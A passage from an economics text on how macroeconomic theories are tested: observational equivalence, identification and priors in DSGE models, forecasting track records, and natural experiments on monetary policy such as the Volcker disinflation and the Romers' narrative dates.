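which is −0.5 + 1 in the first and 0 + 0.5 in the second. The skeptic and the believer in monetary policy infer disturbances of different sizes, but nobody observes the disturbances, so neither can prove the other wrong. The data supply one number, and the economists need two.

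An economist could tell the two accounts apart if the bank sometimes changed its rate for reasons unrelated to the economy, so that r = e + u. Output's response to u is −0.5 if the believer is right and zero if the skeptic is. But the economist has to observe u separately. If u and e have the same variance, regressing output on r gives a slope of exactly zero even under the believer's equation.

### Expected and unexpected money

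In the 1970s, the same data could fit both new classical and Keynesian theories of money. Sargent proved the general result in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (1975) and explained it less formally in *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality*.

Let m(t) be money growth in period t, in points above its long-run average. Suppose that on average 0.8 of one period's growth has carried over into the next, and that people have learned this. If only unexpected money affects output, then

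y(t) = m(t) − 0.8m(t−1)

Suppose money grows by 5 points in one period and 6 in the next. If people always expect 0.8 times the previous period's growth, they expect 4 in the second period, so the surprise is 2 points and output is 2 percent above normal. A Keynesian could estimate the same equation but conclude that faster money growth raises output at once and lowers it in the next period by 0.8 as much, whatever people expect. The 6 points then raise output by 6 percent and the earlier 5 lower it by 4, which also leaves output 2 percent above normal. The two readings agree in every other period too.

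The readings differ over what happens when the central bank changes its behavior.

| Situation | Only surprises matter | Money has fixed delayed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on last period's money growth under the old policy | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| The same weight after a change of policy leads people to expect 0.3 of last period's growth | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Output if the bank holds money growth at 5 points and people know it | normal | 1 percent above normal |

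If the Keynesian reading is right, the central bank can raise output permanently and can also offset slumps by adjusting money growth to past output. If only surprises matter, every predictable rule for money growth has the same effect on output. Sargent showed that for almost any pair of series from an economy under one steady policy, an economist can write down a model of each type, and the two models will have exactly the same errors.

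Only a change of policy can separate the two types of output equation, so Salih Neftci and Sargent looked for one in American data. In quarterly figures from after the Second World War, they found that the pattern of money growth changed in 1965, and they tested whether each equation had stayed the same across the break. If the equation with fixed delayed effects had been stable, there would have been a 0.2 percent chance of a shift as large as the one they found. For the equation with surprises, the chance was 6.2 percent, just above the usual 5 percent threshold. Monthly data for 1919 to 1940, with a break after 1929, gave 0.8 and 7.6 percent. Sargent called this evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular." It favors the theory that only surprises matter, but that theory's equation also came close to failing, and Sargent allowed that both types might be unstable.

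Because Barro's tests treated 1946 to 1977 as a single period, he could separate the theories only by making assumptions about which influences belong in the output equation. Bennett McCallum disputed the equivalence result itself in *On the observational inequivalence of classical and Keynesian models* (1979), and Sargent published a reply.

Sargent's reasoning also casts doubt on the early estimates that seemed to show a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. To estimate *a*, the weight on expected inflation in the Phillips curve, Solow assumed that people eventually expect the whole of any rise in inflation. This is reasonable if rises are permanent. But if only 0.3 of a rise usually lasts into the next period, sensible people will expect 0.3 of last period's inflation. An economist who treats last period's inflation as expected inflation will then estimate *a* at 0.3, even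 if it is really 1. The low estimates of the 1960s were therefore weak evidence against Friedman and Phelps. Estimates of *a* could also rise toward 1 in the 1970s simply because inflation had become more persistent.

### Romer's labor market

Paul Romer generated artificial data on wages and hours worked from a demand curve and a supply curve, each with random disturbances. When he tried to recover the curves with a statistics program, it returned an error. When he added the assumption that the supply curve was vertical, meaning that workers offer the same hours at any wage, the program produced estimates. When he assumed instead that the supply curve passed through the origin, it produced different estimates. At least one of the assumptions was false, but the program ran without error under both.

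The program failed because the data supply only five statistics and the model has six unknowns. The statistics are the average wage, average hours, the variance of each, and the covariance between them. The unknowns are the slope, intercept and disturbance variance of each of the two curves. Determining all six requires one more fact from outside the data.

Suppose that wages and hours, in logarithms, each have a variance of 1 and that their covariance is −0.5. If the hours workers offer do not depend on the wage, these figures imply that a 1 percent rise in the wage reduces the hours firms want by 2 percent. If workers instead offer 1 percent more hours when the wage rises by 1 percent, the same figures imply that firms want only 1 percent fewer hours. An economist who makes the first assumption will therefore predict twice as large a loss of hours from a higher minimum wage as one who makes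 the second, and both models will fit the data perfectly.

Bayesian estimation always gives an answer in such cases because the researcher supplies a prior for every parameter. Suppose the researcher has unlimited data with the statistics above, a tight prior about supply, and almost no prior view about demand.

| Prior range for the rise in hours offered when the wage rises 1 percent (percent) | Resulting range for the fall in hours demanded (percent) |
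|---|---|
| −0.05 to 0.05 | 1.9 to 2.2 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.98 to 1.02 |

The researcher's prior about supply determined which row they ended up in, but a reader would naturally credit the data, because the demand estimate in each row is precise and quite different from the researcher's vague prior about demand. Romer points out that a researcher can try different priors on a parameter that seems unimportant until the estimate of the important parameter comes out as desired.

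He found a hint of this in the user's guide to Dynare, the software that Smets and Wouters used, which lists helping to identify parameters as one advantage of priors. He also cites work showing that the danger is real. Fabio Canova and Luca Sala warned in 2009 that careless use of Bayesian methods can hide a failure of identification. A year later, Alexei Onatski and Noah Williams used different priors in an earlier version of the Smets–Wouters model and got different parameter estimates.

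### Counting the unknowns

Romer argues that the problem grows quickly with the size of the model. In his example, a linear model in which each of seven variables can depend on all the others has 42 slopes and seven constants, or 49 parameters. Matching the model's average for each series to the average in the data gives seven equations, so the researcher must supply 42 of the parameters from other information. If decisions also depend on the expected value of each variable, the model has 98 parameters and the researcher must supply 91.

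The count itself depends on strong assumptions. Romer lets the disturbances in different equations be correlated in any way, since an omitted influence could affect several variables at once. Estimating those correlations uses up all the information in the variances and covariances, which leaves him only the averages. He also assumes that disturbances are independent from one period to the next and that no variable depends on past values, so the movement of the series over time carries no information. Finally, he lets every variable enter every equation.

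The Smets–Wouters model also uses data on seven variables, but it differs from the model behind Romer's count of 42 missing numbers. In it, past values matter, shocks persist, most shocks are unrelated to one another, and theory keeps most variables out of most equations. These restrictions supply the information that the 42 numbers would otherwise have to provide. Romer can reply that he doubts these restrictions. His count is best read as a measure of how much a theory must contribute before we can learn anything about causes from the data. It doesn't prove that the parameters of this particular model are undetermined.

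*Local Identification in DSGE Models* (Iskrev, 2009) offers a more direct check for models of this kind. Iskrev takes the model's structure as given and tests whether its parameters affect the variances and covariances of the data, including covariances between quarters. Seven series have 28 distinct variances and covariances within a quarter, and each quarterly lag adds 49 more, so four lags give 224. But having more statistics than parameters does not guarantee that the data can determine every parameter. Iskrev therefore calculates how each statistic responds to a small change in each parameter. If changing a parameter has no effect, or has the same effect as changing another parameter, the data cannot determine it. For example, two parameters that appear in the model only as a product can't be estimated separately. Passing the test rules out such failures near the chosen values, though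 a very different set of values might still imply the same variances and covariances.

Romer cites the version Iskrev published in 2010, along with work by Ivana Komunjer and Serena Ng, for the finding that the Smets–Wouters model is not identified without information from the priors. Smets and Wouters had fixed three parameters for this reason. Caglar, Chadha and Shibayama (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of DSGE models*, tested the remaining parameters by using the model to generate artificial data sets of increasing length and checking how quickly the estimates became more precise. The estimates of the shock processes improved as they should, but most of the others did not. Those others include how often firms change their prices, which the schools disagree about. This evidence supports Romer's conclusion more than it supports his arithmetic.

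Romer also credits Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, with noticing that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of variables. Sims was writing about vector autoregressions, systems of equations that predict each variable from past values of all the variables. His had six variables and four quarterly lags, so it had 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 coefficients on past values. A longer record would supply the observations that a vector autoregression lacks, but it would not solve the problem in Romer's labor market, however long it was.

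Sims raised Romer's main complaint against the large Keynesian models. Their builders estimated the demand for labor, consumption and other things using a separate list of influences for each, and Sims called the choice of what to leave off each list "incredible." He thought rational expectations made the problem worse. For example, an economist might use Brazilian frosts to separate the supply of coffee from American demand if the frosts affected only supply. But Americans who read about a frost may stock up before the price rises, which changes demand too.

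Sims was less pessimistic than Romer about the consequences. He held that a model with false restrictions can still forecast well, and may even forecast better because of them. He also showed that data can reject some theories without such restrictions. In one version of Sargent's model, the behavior of households and firms explains the shape of the business cycle, so output and other real variables should evolve independently of the money supply and the price level. Sims found that the American money supply and the West German price level strongly affected later values of real variables. A new classical economist could still explain the findings with persistent shocks to technology and tastes, but would have to leave those shocks unexplained.

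### The defense of DSGE models

Christiano and colleagues concede that many DSGE models are observationally equivalent on macroeconomic data. They argue that economists can still choose between the models using data on households and firms, because the models describe how both behave. Suppose a model matches the economy's response to an interest rate shock only if firms change their prices every two years. Records of individual prices show that firms change them much more often, so a researcher should bring in this evidence through a prior that makes such values very unlikely. Christiano and colleagues add that good researchers report the prior and the estimate for each parameter side by side, so that readers can see what the data contributed.

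This is a good answer for price changes, which economists can observe. Comparing estimates with their priors side by side is a weaker safeguard than it appears. In the labor market example, the comparison would show that the data had not moved the estimate for supply from its prior, but not that the estimate for demand depended on that prior. To find that out, the researcher has to re-estimate the model with other priors.

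Data on households and firms also leave some parts of the models untested. Smets and Wouters, with Jordi Galí, later found that adding shocks to how much people value leisure could make the unexplained shocks to wage and price markups much smaller. Economists have no direct measure of either kind of shock.

Christiano and colleagues also defend DSGE models for being open to inspection. They argue that assessing a policy change always requires some model, because no two historical episodes are the same. An adviser who uses several small models has to combine their results by private judgment, whereas a DSGE model puts the assumptions in equations that critics can attack. Romer holds that the mathematics hides the assumptions. He derives a labor supply curve from a household's choices and gets an intercept of zero, the same restriction he had earlier imposed by hand. The zero comes from an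 assumption about the average value of a random disturbance to tastes, which few readers would question.

Both descriptions apply to the same models. Anyone can read the equations, but finding out which assumption produced a result takes further work, such as Iskrev's test or a second estimation with different priors. The defense is therefore strongest when a model's builders publish these checks.

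### Judging models by causal effects

Nakamura and Steinsson propose a different way to choose between models. Economists usually compare a model with simple statistics, or moments, such as the variance of output or the correlation between output and hours. Nakamura and Steinsson prefer to use estimates of how the economy responds to a particular shock, which they call identified moments. Under this approach, economists first measure a causal effect as well as they can, then ask which models reproduce it. In the example of the reacting central bank, the response of output to u is an identified moment, while the slope of the ordinary regression is a simple moment that both the believer and the skeptic can explain.

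One main example uses the stimulus payments that the US government sent to households. The timing was random, so researchers could compare households that had received the money with similar households still waiting for it. Households spent roughly a quarter of the money on nondurable goods within three months, or about $150 of a $600 payment. In a simple model where households can borrow and insure themselves freely, a family with forty years ahead of it would spread the money over its lifetime and spend only about $4 more each quarter. Models in which some households lack self-control or cannot borrow come much closer to the observed spending.

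The effect of house prices on spending is harder to measure, because a local boom raises both. Atif Mian, Kamalesh Rao and Amir Sufi used the fact that a national shock moves house prices more in cities where it is difficult to build. They found that a 10 percent fall in housing wealth reduced consumption by 6 to 8 percent. An influential model with complete insurance markets implies no reduction. The estimate is reliable only if cities with little buildable land do not respond differently to national shocks for other reasons, and economists have questioned that assumption. As with other regional estimates, economists also need a complete model to work out the effect on the whole country.

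Estimates such as the response of household spending to a stimulus payment test one part of a model at a time. That response depends mostly on how households make decisions. A correlation between house prices and spending depends on almost everything in the economy, including which shocks cause recessions, so a modeler can fix a poor fit by changing any of many parts of the model. Nakamura and Steinsson accept that several models will usually fit any one estimate, and they consider an estimate useful if it rules out an important group of models.

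But an estimate that doesn't depend on the rest of a model can't test the rest of it. Nakamura and Steinsson point out that the conclusion from the stimulus payments holds whether or not prices are sticky. Real-business-cycle theorists can fit the evidence by adding limits on borrowing to their flexible-price models, and New Keynesians can do the same with their sticky-price models. To choose between these models, economists need to measure how output responds to a monetary shock, which is much harder.

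## Forecasting records and what they can settle

Forecasting seems to offer an easier test, because nobody has to isolate a cause. A model predicts next year's inflation or output, and a year later anyone can measure the error. Economists were running such tests by the early 1950s. The tests usually include a benchmark that uses no economic theory, such as a rule that next year's inflation will equal this year's. If a model can't beat that rule, its theory hasn't improved the forecast.

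### Keynesian models against simple rules

*The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States* (Cooper, 1972) tested seven models that economists had built to predict the components of national spending. Cooper re-estimated all seven on data for 1949 to 1960, then used each to forecast one quarter ahead over the next five years. He compared their forecasts with those of a mechanical rule that predicted each variable from its own recent values. The rule was the most accurate for 18 of the 33 variables. The best of the models came first for only seven, though one of those was real output. Cooper also found that most of the models' equations had shifted between the two periods.

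Charles Nelson (1972), in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*, made a similar comparison with the large model that the Fed and MIT had developed. His simple equations predicted more accurately than the model for quarters after the estimation period.

Stephen Goldfeld, who had built one of Cooper's seven models, objected that a horizon of one quarter favors the mechanical rule. He gave average errors for forecasts of real output from 1955 to 1966, in billions of dollars:

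| Quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule based on past output | 3.60 | 6.93 | 9.55 | 11.39 | 13.17 | 14.43 |
| Commerce Department model | 2.35 | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.92 | 5.42 | 5.82 |

The objection is fair, since a government planning a tax cut has to look more than three months ahead. But such simulations usually give the model the actual later values of government spending and other outside variables, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

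Goldfeld also showed how much a model's score depends on side assumptions. He took a version of the Fed's large model, removed its equations for the stock market and currency, and treated those variables as known. For 1958 to 1968, this change lowered the model's mean squared error for output from 12.2 to 9.9, but for 1963 to 1968 it raised the error from 9.6 to 12.4.

Neither contest compared one school with another. The mechanical rule did well, but it has no policy implications, so its success was evidence against the Keynesian models without supporting monetarism or any other school.

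### Forecasting a stable economy

Atkeson and Ohanian (2001) ran the same kind of test on the amended Phillips curve for 1984 to 1999 in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* Clement (2001) summarizes the results in *The Magic's Gone*. A no-change forecast, which assumed inflation would stay the same, was 88 percent more accurate than the textbook curve, in which the change in inflation depends on unemployment. It was at least 4 percent more accurate than a version that used an index of 85 economic indicators, and about as accurate as one that added past values of inflation and unemployment. The Fed staff's forecasts for 1984 to 1996 had errors 1 percent larger than the no-change forecast. Atkeson and Ohanian found that the Phillips curve forecasts were no better than a coin flip at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall.

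The Phillips curve had become much flatter. In data for 1960 to 1983, 4 percent unemployment implied that inflation would rise by about one percentage point over the next year, but in the later data it implied a rise of only a quarter of a point. The San Francisco Fed's FRBSF Economic Letter (2002) gives three possible reasons for such shifts: changes in monetary policy that alter people's expectations, changes in the makeup of the labor force, and changes in productivity.

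Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, tested the Smets–Wouters model against a Bayesian vector autoregression and the Fed staff's forecasts. They re-estimated the model for each of 104 staff forecasts from 1992 to 2004, using only the data available on that date. Its errors were similar to those of its rivals and often smaller. Edge and Gürkaynak then asked how much of the variation in the outcomes each forecast explained, in percent:

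| Forecast | Inflation, current quarter | Inflation, next quarter | Inflation, three quarters on | Output growth, current quarter | Output growth, next quarter | Output growth, three quarters on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGE model | 13 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Vector autoregression | 17 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fed staff | 48 | 8 | 2 | 13 | 1 | 0 |

The Fed staff did well on current inflation, for which they already had partial data, but all three methods explained less than a tenth of the variation in later quarters. Predicting the period's average inflation and growth every time would have been about as accurate.

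Christopher Sims objected, in a comment published with the paper, that nobody could have known those averages in advance. He argued that a forecast is poor only if a feasible method would have done better, and the DSGE model beat the feasible statistical methods by a significant margin. He was right about the averages. But the forecasts also benefited from hindsight, because the percentages in the table are calculated after correcting each forecast's average error, and they are still close to zero.

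Edge and Gürkaynak attribute the result to successful monetary policy. Suppose that if the central bank did nothing, inflation would differ from its target by a foreseeable amount plus an unrelated surprise, each typically one percentage point in size. The bank offsets some of the foreseeable part.

| Share of the foreseeable part that the bank offsets | Typical error of a forecaster who knows the true model | Typical error of a forecaster who always predicts the target |
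|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Half | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Four fifths | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Knowing the true model helps forecast inflation when the central bank does nothing, but not when the bank offsets every predictable change. The true model can therefore forecast no better than a constant. A false model in which inflation varies at random around a constant also implies that forecasts will fail, so Edge and Gürkaynak conclude that forecasts from a period of such policy can't show which model is right. Christina and David Romer had found that the Fed staff forecast inflation very well up to eight quarters ahead, but their sample included years when inflation swung widely.

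The explanation works less well for output. The Smets–Wouters model has sticky wages as well as sticky prices, so a central bank that holds inflation steady does not also stabilize the output gap. Edge and Gürkaynak did not calculate how much predictable movement the model implies. When they presented the paper, David Romer pointed out that the output gap seems partly predictable, and that in New Keynesian models inflation should then be partly predictable too.

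### Missed recessions

Recessions are the largest movements that forecasters have to predict. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) studied 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 and identified 153 recessions, defined as calendar years in which output fell. They counted a recession as missed if the average private forecast was for growth.

| Date of forecast | Recessions missed, out of 153 | Average forecast error (percentage points) |
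|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | −5.9 |
| October of the year before | 139 | −4.8 |
| April of the recession year | 69 | −2.0 |
| October of the recession year | 35 | −0.4 |

Forecasts from the International Monetary Fund were almost identical. The April forecasts gave only eight false alarms for the 1,153 years without a recession.

The count is somewhat unfair to forecasters. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a recession at 30 percent, when the usual rate is about 12, and expects output to fall 3 percent in a recession and grow 3.5 percent otherwise. Her average forecast is growth of about 1.6 percent, which An and colleagues would count as a miss, although she saw that the risk was well above normal. Averaging can't excuse all the misses in April of the recession year itself. An and colleagues also found that forecasters revised their numbers in small steps in the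 same direction, so they were slow to use information they already had. They were slow to recognize booms too.

In January 2008 private forecasters expected the American economy to grow by about 3 percent in 2009, but it shrank by about 3 percent. Edge and Gürkaynak found that a DSGE model, a vector autoregression and a survey of private forecasters all missed the recession at first and then underestimated its depth. The private forecasters improved as each quarter approached, because they saw monthly data and followed the news. The DSGE model had no financial sector and no lower limit on interest rates, and during the crisis it predicted rates far below zero.

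In his 2003 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Robert Lucas said that the "central problem of depression prevention has been solved." He argued that better incentives to work and save would do more good than further smoothing of the business cycle. After the financial crisis, in an August 2009 essay in *The Economist*, he wrote that economists will never have models that forecast sudden falls in asset prices, because investors would use any reliable formula and prices would fall at once. He added that the Fed's simulations before the crisis were forecasts of what would happen if no crisis occurred.

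Lucas's argument about asset prices explains why nobody could name the date of the crash. It excuses overlooking the danger less well, since an economist can see that banks have borrowed heavily without knowing when they will fail. His condition that no crisis occurs also exempts the forecasts from judgment in the years when they matter most. His 2003 claim is harder to judge because it was about what policy can prevent. American output fell by about 4 percent in the Great Recession, compared with more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933. A defender can say that the Fed's emergency lending prevented a depression, as Lucas's claim implied it could, but nobody observed the economy without that lending.

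### The Bank of England's forecasts

In 2023 the Bank of England's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chairman, to review its forecasting, which had badly underestimated inflation. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the Bank's accuracy had worsened since the pandemic about as much as that of other major central banks. He was more critical of its methods, citing weaknesses in its main model and outdated software. The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all twelve of his recommendations, which aimed partly to help its staff learn from past errors. Hendry and Muellbauer (2024), in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, called the report's language diplomatic but thought it exposed some "deep-seated failings," and they added a few more.

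The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compared a decade of the Bank's forecasts with simple statistical models, a survey of outside forecasters, and the Bank's own DSGE model run without human judgment. None of these would have been more accurate than the Bank's forecasts. Coroneo (2026), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, used a separate test and reached a similar conclusion about the inflation forecasts.

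Yet the Bank's forecasts had large and persistent errors. Inflation peaked in late 2022 at more than 8 percentage points above the mid-2021 forecasts. The Bank had also overpredicted unemployment since 2015. Its output forecasts look more accurate when judged against the first published figures than against the revised ones.

These errors are little evidence for or against New Keynesian theory. The Bank builds its forecasts around a New Keynesian model, but it also uses statistical models for the first two quarters, specialized models for wages and other variables, financial markets' expectations of interest rates, and the judgment of its staff and policymakers. When a forecast fails, a New Keynesian can reasonably blame any of these other inputs.

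### Forecasting and knowing what a policy does

A relationship can be useful for forecasting and still be a bad guide to policy. In 2008, for example, a forecaster could reasonably have taken a deep interest rate cut as a sign that output would fall, even though the cuts did not cause the slump. Lucas had not disputed the short-term forecasts of the large Keynesian models, but he argued that the models could not be used to evaluate policy.

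An economist can also be right about a policy's effects and still forecast badly. Suppose interest rate changes typically move a year's output by 0.5 percent and everything else moves it by 2 percent. Someone who knows nothing about the effect of interest rates will have a typical error of 2.06 percentage points, and someone who knows it exactly will have an error of 2.00. That is a reduction of only 3 percent, which would be almost impossible to detect in a few dozen forecasts.

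Ricardo Reis made a similar point in his comment on Edge and Gürkaynak's paper. He noted that two economists at the same conference had estimated the effect of a federal law on school results, and nobody expected them to forecast the country's test scores as well. To show what a DSGE model can do, Reis used one to calculate what would have happened if the Fed had not cut rates sharply after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. The model implied that inflation in the second quarter of 2003 would have been close to zero instead of 0.3 percent for the quarter, and that output would have shrunk by 0.2 to 0.3 percent a quarter during most of 2002 and 2003. These figures are useful to a policymaker if they are right, but no later data can confirm them.

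Sims thought that forecasts could provide some evidence about policy effects. Interest rates varied a good deal between 1992 and 2006, and the model predicted much of that variation. The model also implies that interest rates strongly affect the economy, so if its estimate of that effect had been wrong, its forecasts of output and inflation should have been wrong too. This argument would be convincing if the Fed had changed the way it set rates. As long as a central bank keeps reacting to the economy in the same way, a skeptic who attributes the movements in output to unobserved disturbances can produce the same forecasts.

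### How much repeated failure should count

Reis did not think that these arguments excused the DSGE models. He argued that if stable policy had made the economy unpredictable, errors as large and lasting as those of 2008 to 2010 should have been very unlikely, unless monetary policy had suddenly stopped working. He thought it more likely that larger shocks had exposed faults in the models. He also saw poor forecasts as a strong hint that a model's predictions about policy might be wrong.

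A calculation supports him. Suppose a sound theory would miss a given turning point half the time and an unsound one 80 percent of the time. Someone who starts with even odds that the theory is sound should lower that probability to about 9 percent after five independent misses. A school that explains away each miss separately ignores how much they count against it together.

When several schools fail to forecast the same crisis, their failures are not independent, since one shared omission, such as the lack of a financial sector, can cause all of them. If every school fails, confidence in each should fall by a similar amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. The failures are then evidence for a theory that nobody has yet developed.

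A failed forecast separates the schools better when it depends on a claim that only one of them makes. Milton Friedman's prediction of a surge in inflation in 1984 was such a forecast, because it relied on money growth. The failure to foresee the 2008 crisis did not depend on the New Keynesians' claim that prices are sticky, so they could keep that claim and add banks to their models. Edge and Gürkaynak expected such repairs and wrote that the real test of the new models would be whether they could explain the first business cycle after their creation, even if they did not forecast it. Reis wanted economists to compare what a model predicts about a policy with the effects that natural experiments reveal.

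## Natural experiments on monetary and fiscal policy

Economists learn most about a policy when it changes for reasons that have little to do with the state of the economy. They have looked for such changes mainly to find out whether monetary policy affects output at all and how large the fiscal multiplier is. The best-known American case is the Fed's fight against inflation after 1979.

### The Volcker disinflation

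When Paul Volcker became chairman of the Fed in August 1979, the real federal funds rate was about zero. According to Paul Romer, it soon rose to about 5 percent, and it was higher in Volcker's term than at any other time since World War II. Two recessions followed. In the first, output fell 2.2 percent and unemployment rose from 6.3 to 7.8 percent. In the second, output fell 2.9 percent and unemployment rose from 7.2 to 10.8 percent.

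The episode is more informative than a single tightening followed by a slump because the Fed changed course twice, as Nakamura and Steinsson describe. A single tightening and slump would be weak evidence, since much else happened in 1980.

| Period | What the Fed did | What output did |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 to March 1980 | Raised interest rates sharply | Fell in the spring and summer of 1980 |
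| Spring and summer 1980 | Let rates fall by 9 percentage points | Rebounded in late 1980 |
| November 1980 to mid-1982 | Raised rates to nearly 20 percent and kept policy tight | Fell heavily in 1981 and 1982 |
| Late 1982 | Eased, with inflation down to 5 percent | Began to recover |

Nakamura and Steinsson think the close timing makes the case persuasive. It is hard to reconcile with Milton Friedman's view that monetary policy works with a long delay, because output changed direction within months each time. A monetarist could attribute the 1980 recession to a tightening in 1978, but that wouldn't explain the quick rebound.

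### Why output fell

New Keynesians have the simplest explanation. Firms and unions did not slow their price and wage increases immediately, so higher nominal interest rates also raised real rates, and people borrowed and spent less.

Monetarists agree that the Fed caused the recessions, but they put more weight on what came later. Hetzel points out that Keynesians had expected price stability to require repeated large rises in unemployment, whereas the economy was fairly calm after 1982. Keynesians did overestimate how much output would be lost in lowering inflation. In 1978 Arthur Okun surveyed the models of the time and found that they implied an average loss of about 10 percent of a year's output for each point off inflation. Goodfriend and King (2005), in *The Incredible Volcker Disinflation*, put the total loss at about 20 percent of a year's output. Inflation fell by 6 to 10 points,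 depending on the index, so the loss was 2 or 3 percent per point.

Many economists credit Volcker's credibility for these relatively small losses. If people believe that inflation will fall, they ask for smaller raises, and the central bank needs less unemployment to bring inflation down. Goodfriend and King argue instead that the losses were large because firms and households expected high inflation to return. In their model, this disbelief accounts for all of the losses. Economists can therefore use credibility, or the lack of it, to explain the same recessions as either mild or severe. Bond yields give a partial check. Ten-year Treasury bonds yielded more than 15 percent in the autumn of 1981, when inflation was already falling, so lenders probably doubted the Fed. But yields also rise when investors expect high real rates, which the Fed was causing.

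The credibility story works better as an addition to the New Keynesian account than as a rival to it. A disinflation that nobody believes in is a surprise, as in new classical models, but a baker who can reset her price every morning has little reason to care whether inflation will return next year. Disbelief can reduce output for three years only if firms and unions set prices and wages in advance.

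A real-business-cycle theorist has to find other causes, such as the oil shocks of September 1979 and February 1981 or the government's credit restrictions between March and July 1980. Another candidate is the Reagan tax cuts, which took effect in stages and so gave people a reason to put off work and investment until tax rates were lower. These causes could explain part of the recessions, but not why the real interest rate rose by five points and stayed high. Paul Romer says that anyone who denies the Fed's influence must believe that an imaginary shock raised the rate.

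He also criticizes Smets and Wouters for finding that monetary shocks explain only a small fraction of the movement in output, even though their data include these years. The criticism is partly unfair, because their figure measures only the effect of departures from the Fed's usual behavior, averaged over four decades, and their model allows the Fed's regular reactions to have large effects.

### Dating the Fed's decisions

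Friedman and Schwartz compared three of the Fed's actions between the world wars to the crucial experiments of physics. In one, in October 1931, the Fed raised its lending rate from 1.5 to 3.5 percent to protect the dollar, but industrial production had already been falling for two years and kept falling at about the same rate. In another, the Fed doubled the reserves that banks had to hold, in steps announced between July 1936 and January 1937, and industrial production fell by a third between May 1937 and May 1938. The government also raised taxes and cut spending in 1937, and Keynesians used to cite the same recession as evidence that fiscal policy affects the economy.

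In *Does Monetary Policy Matter?*, Romer and Romer (1989) suspected that Friedman and Schwartz had unconsciously looked harder for monetary mistakes just before slumps. For example, Friedman and Schwartz made little of the Fed's increase in reserve requirements in late 1941, when output was booming because of the war, although it was as large as each of the last two increases of 1936–37.

Christina and David Romer tried to avoid this bias by applying a narrow rule to the Fed's postwar records. They counted a decision only if policymakers thought current inflation was too high and were willing to accept lower output to reduce it. They left out tightening meant to hold back a boom, because the boom might have ended anyway. This rule excluded the tight credit of 1966 but included October 1947. One Fed economist had told the rate-setting committee earlier that year that there "would and should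 be a mild recession."

The Romers found six such decisions between 1947 and 1979. They estimated how industrial production and unemployment normally move given their past values, and measured how far each series departed from that path after each decision. After 33 months, industrial production was on average 12 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and after 34 months unemployment was 2.1 percentage points higher. They then repeated the exercise 200 times with six random dates, and only one trial produced as large a fall in production.

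### Oil shocks and other objections

Hoover and Perez (1994), in *Post hoc ergo propter once more*, mainly objected that the Romers' dates fall close to oil shocks. They added that the method can't distinguish a Fed that acts from one that only announces its intentions. But short-term interest rates rose by 16 to 40 percent of their previous level around each of the six decisions.

The overlap with oil shocks is harder to answer. In *Monetary-Policy Matters* (1994), the Romers added oil shocks to their equations and found that the effect of monetary policy was still large, though in some versions only marginally significant. When they also included a seventh decision, from December 1988, the effect became highly significant. Hoover and Perez replied in *Money May Matter, but How Could You Know* (1994) that they had never denied that money matters, and argued that more evidence of the same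 kind could not show it.

In *Does Monetary Policy Matter?*, Romer and Romer (2023) reread the record from 1946 to 2016, this time using the full minutes and transcripts, which run to 50 to 100 pages per meeting. They confirmed all seven decisions, moving one by a month, and found two more contractions, in September 1958 and May 1981, and one expansion, in January 1972. The table shows the nine contractions beside the oil shocks that Nakamura and Steinsson list.

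| Fed decision | Nearest oil shock | Timing of the oil shock |
|---|---|---|
| October 1947 | December 1947 | 2 months after |
| August 1955 | June 1956 | 10 months after |
| September 1958 | February 1957 | 19 months before |
| December 1968 | March 1969 | 3 months after |
| April 1974 | January 1974 | 3 months before |
| August 1978 | March 1978 | 5 months before |
| October 1979 | September 1979 | 1 month before |
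| May 1981 | February 1981 | 3 months before |
| December 1988 | December 1988 | Same month |

When an oil shock came after the Fed's decision to tighten, it can't have prompted that decision, though it could still have caused the recession. The September 1958 decision is the only one with no oil shock close to it, so it is the best case for separating the effect of tightening from the effect of oil. For about a year afterward, output grew faster than the Romers' forecasting equation predicted. It then grew slowly or shrank, and ended up moderately below the forecast. This fits a monetary effect, but a slower and weaker one than the average across the decisions suggests, and it is a single case.

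Leeper (1997), in *Narrative and VAR approaches to monetary policy*, argued that past economic data could predict the Romers' dates. If so, the Fed was still responding to the economy and the dates were not natural experiments. He also found that prices did not fall after the dates and were about 5 percent higher four years later, an odd result for a contraction. The Romers tested his equation by leaving out one date at a time, and it could not predict the missing date. Nakamura and Steinsson cite this as a sign that the equation had fitted chance patterns in the data.

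With the revised dates, a monetary contraction raises unemployment by 1.6 points after 27 months and lowers output by 4.4 percent after nine quarters. Leaving out any one date barely changes these results. Inflation eventually falls by about 1.5 points, but this estimate is less precise, and inflation rose after the decisions of 1968, 1974 and 1978. The rereading is reassuring about the dates, though the same two people did both readings. Nakamura and Steinsson worry that such work is laborious to replicate, which makes it hard for others to detect unconscious bias.

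### What counts as the best evidence

Nakamura and Steinsson asked prominent macroeconomists for the most convincing evidence that monetary policy affects the real economy. The most common answers were Friedman and Schwartz's history, the Volcker disinflation, and a 1986 paper by Michael Mussa on exchange rates. Nobody mentioned the statistical models common in the journals, and a fair number said they were sure that monetary policy has no effect on output.

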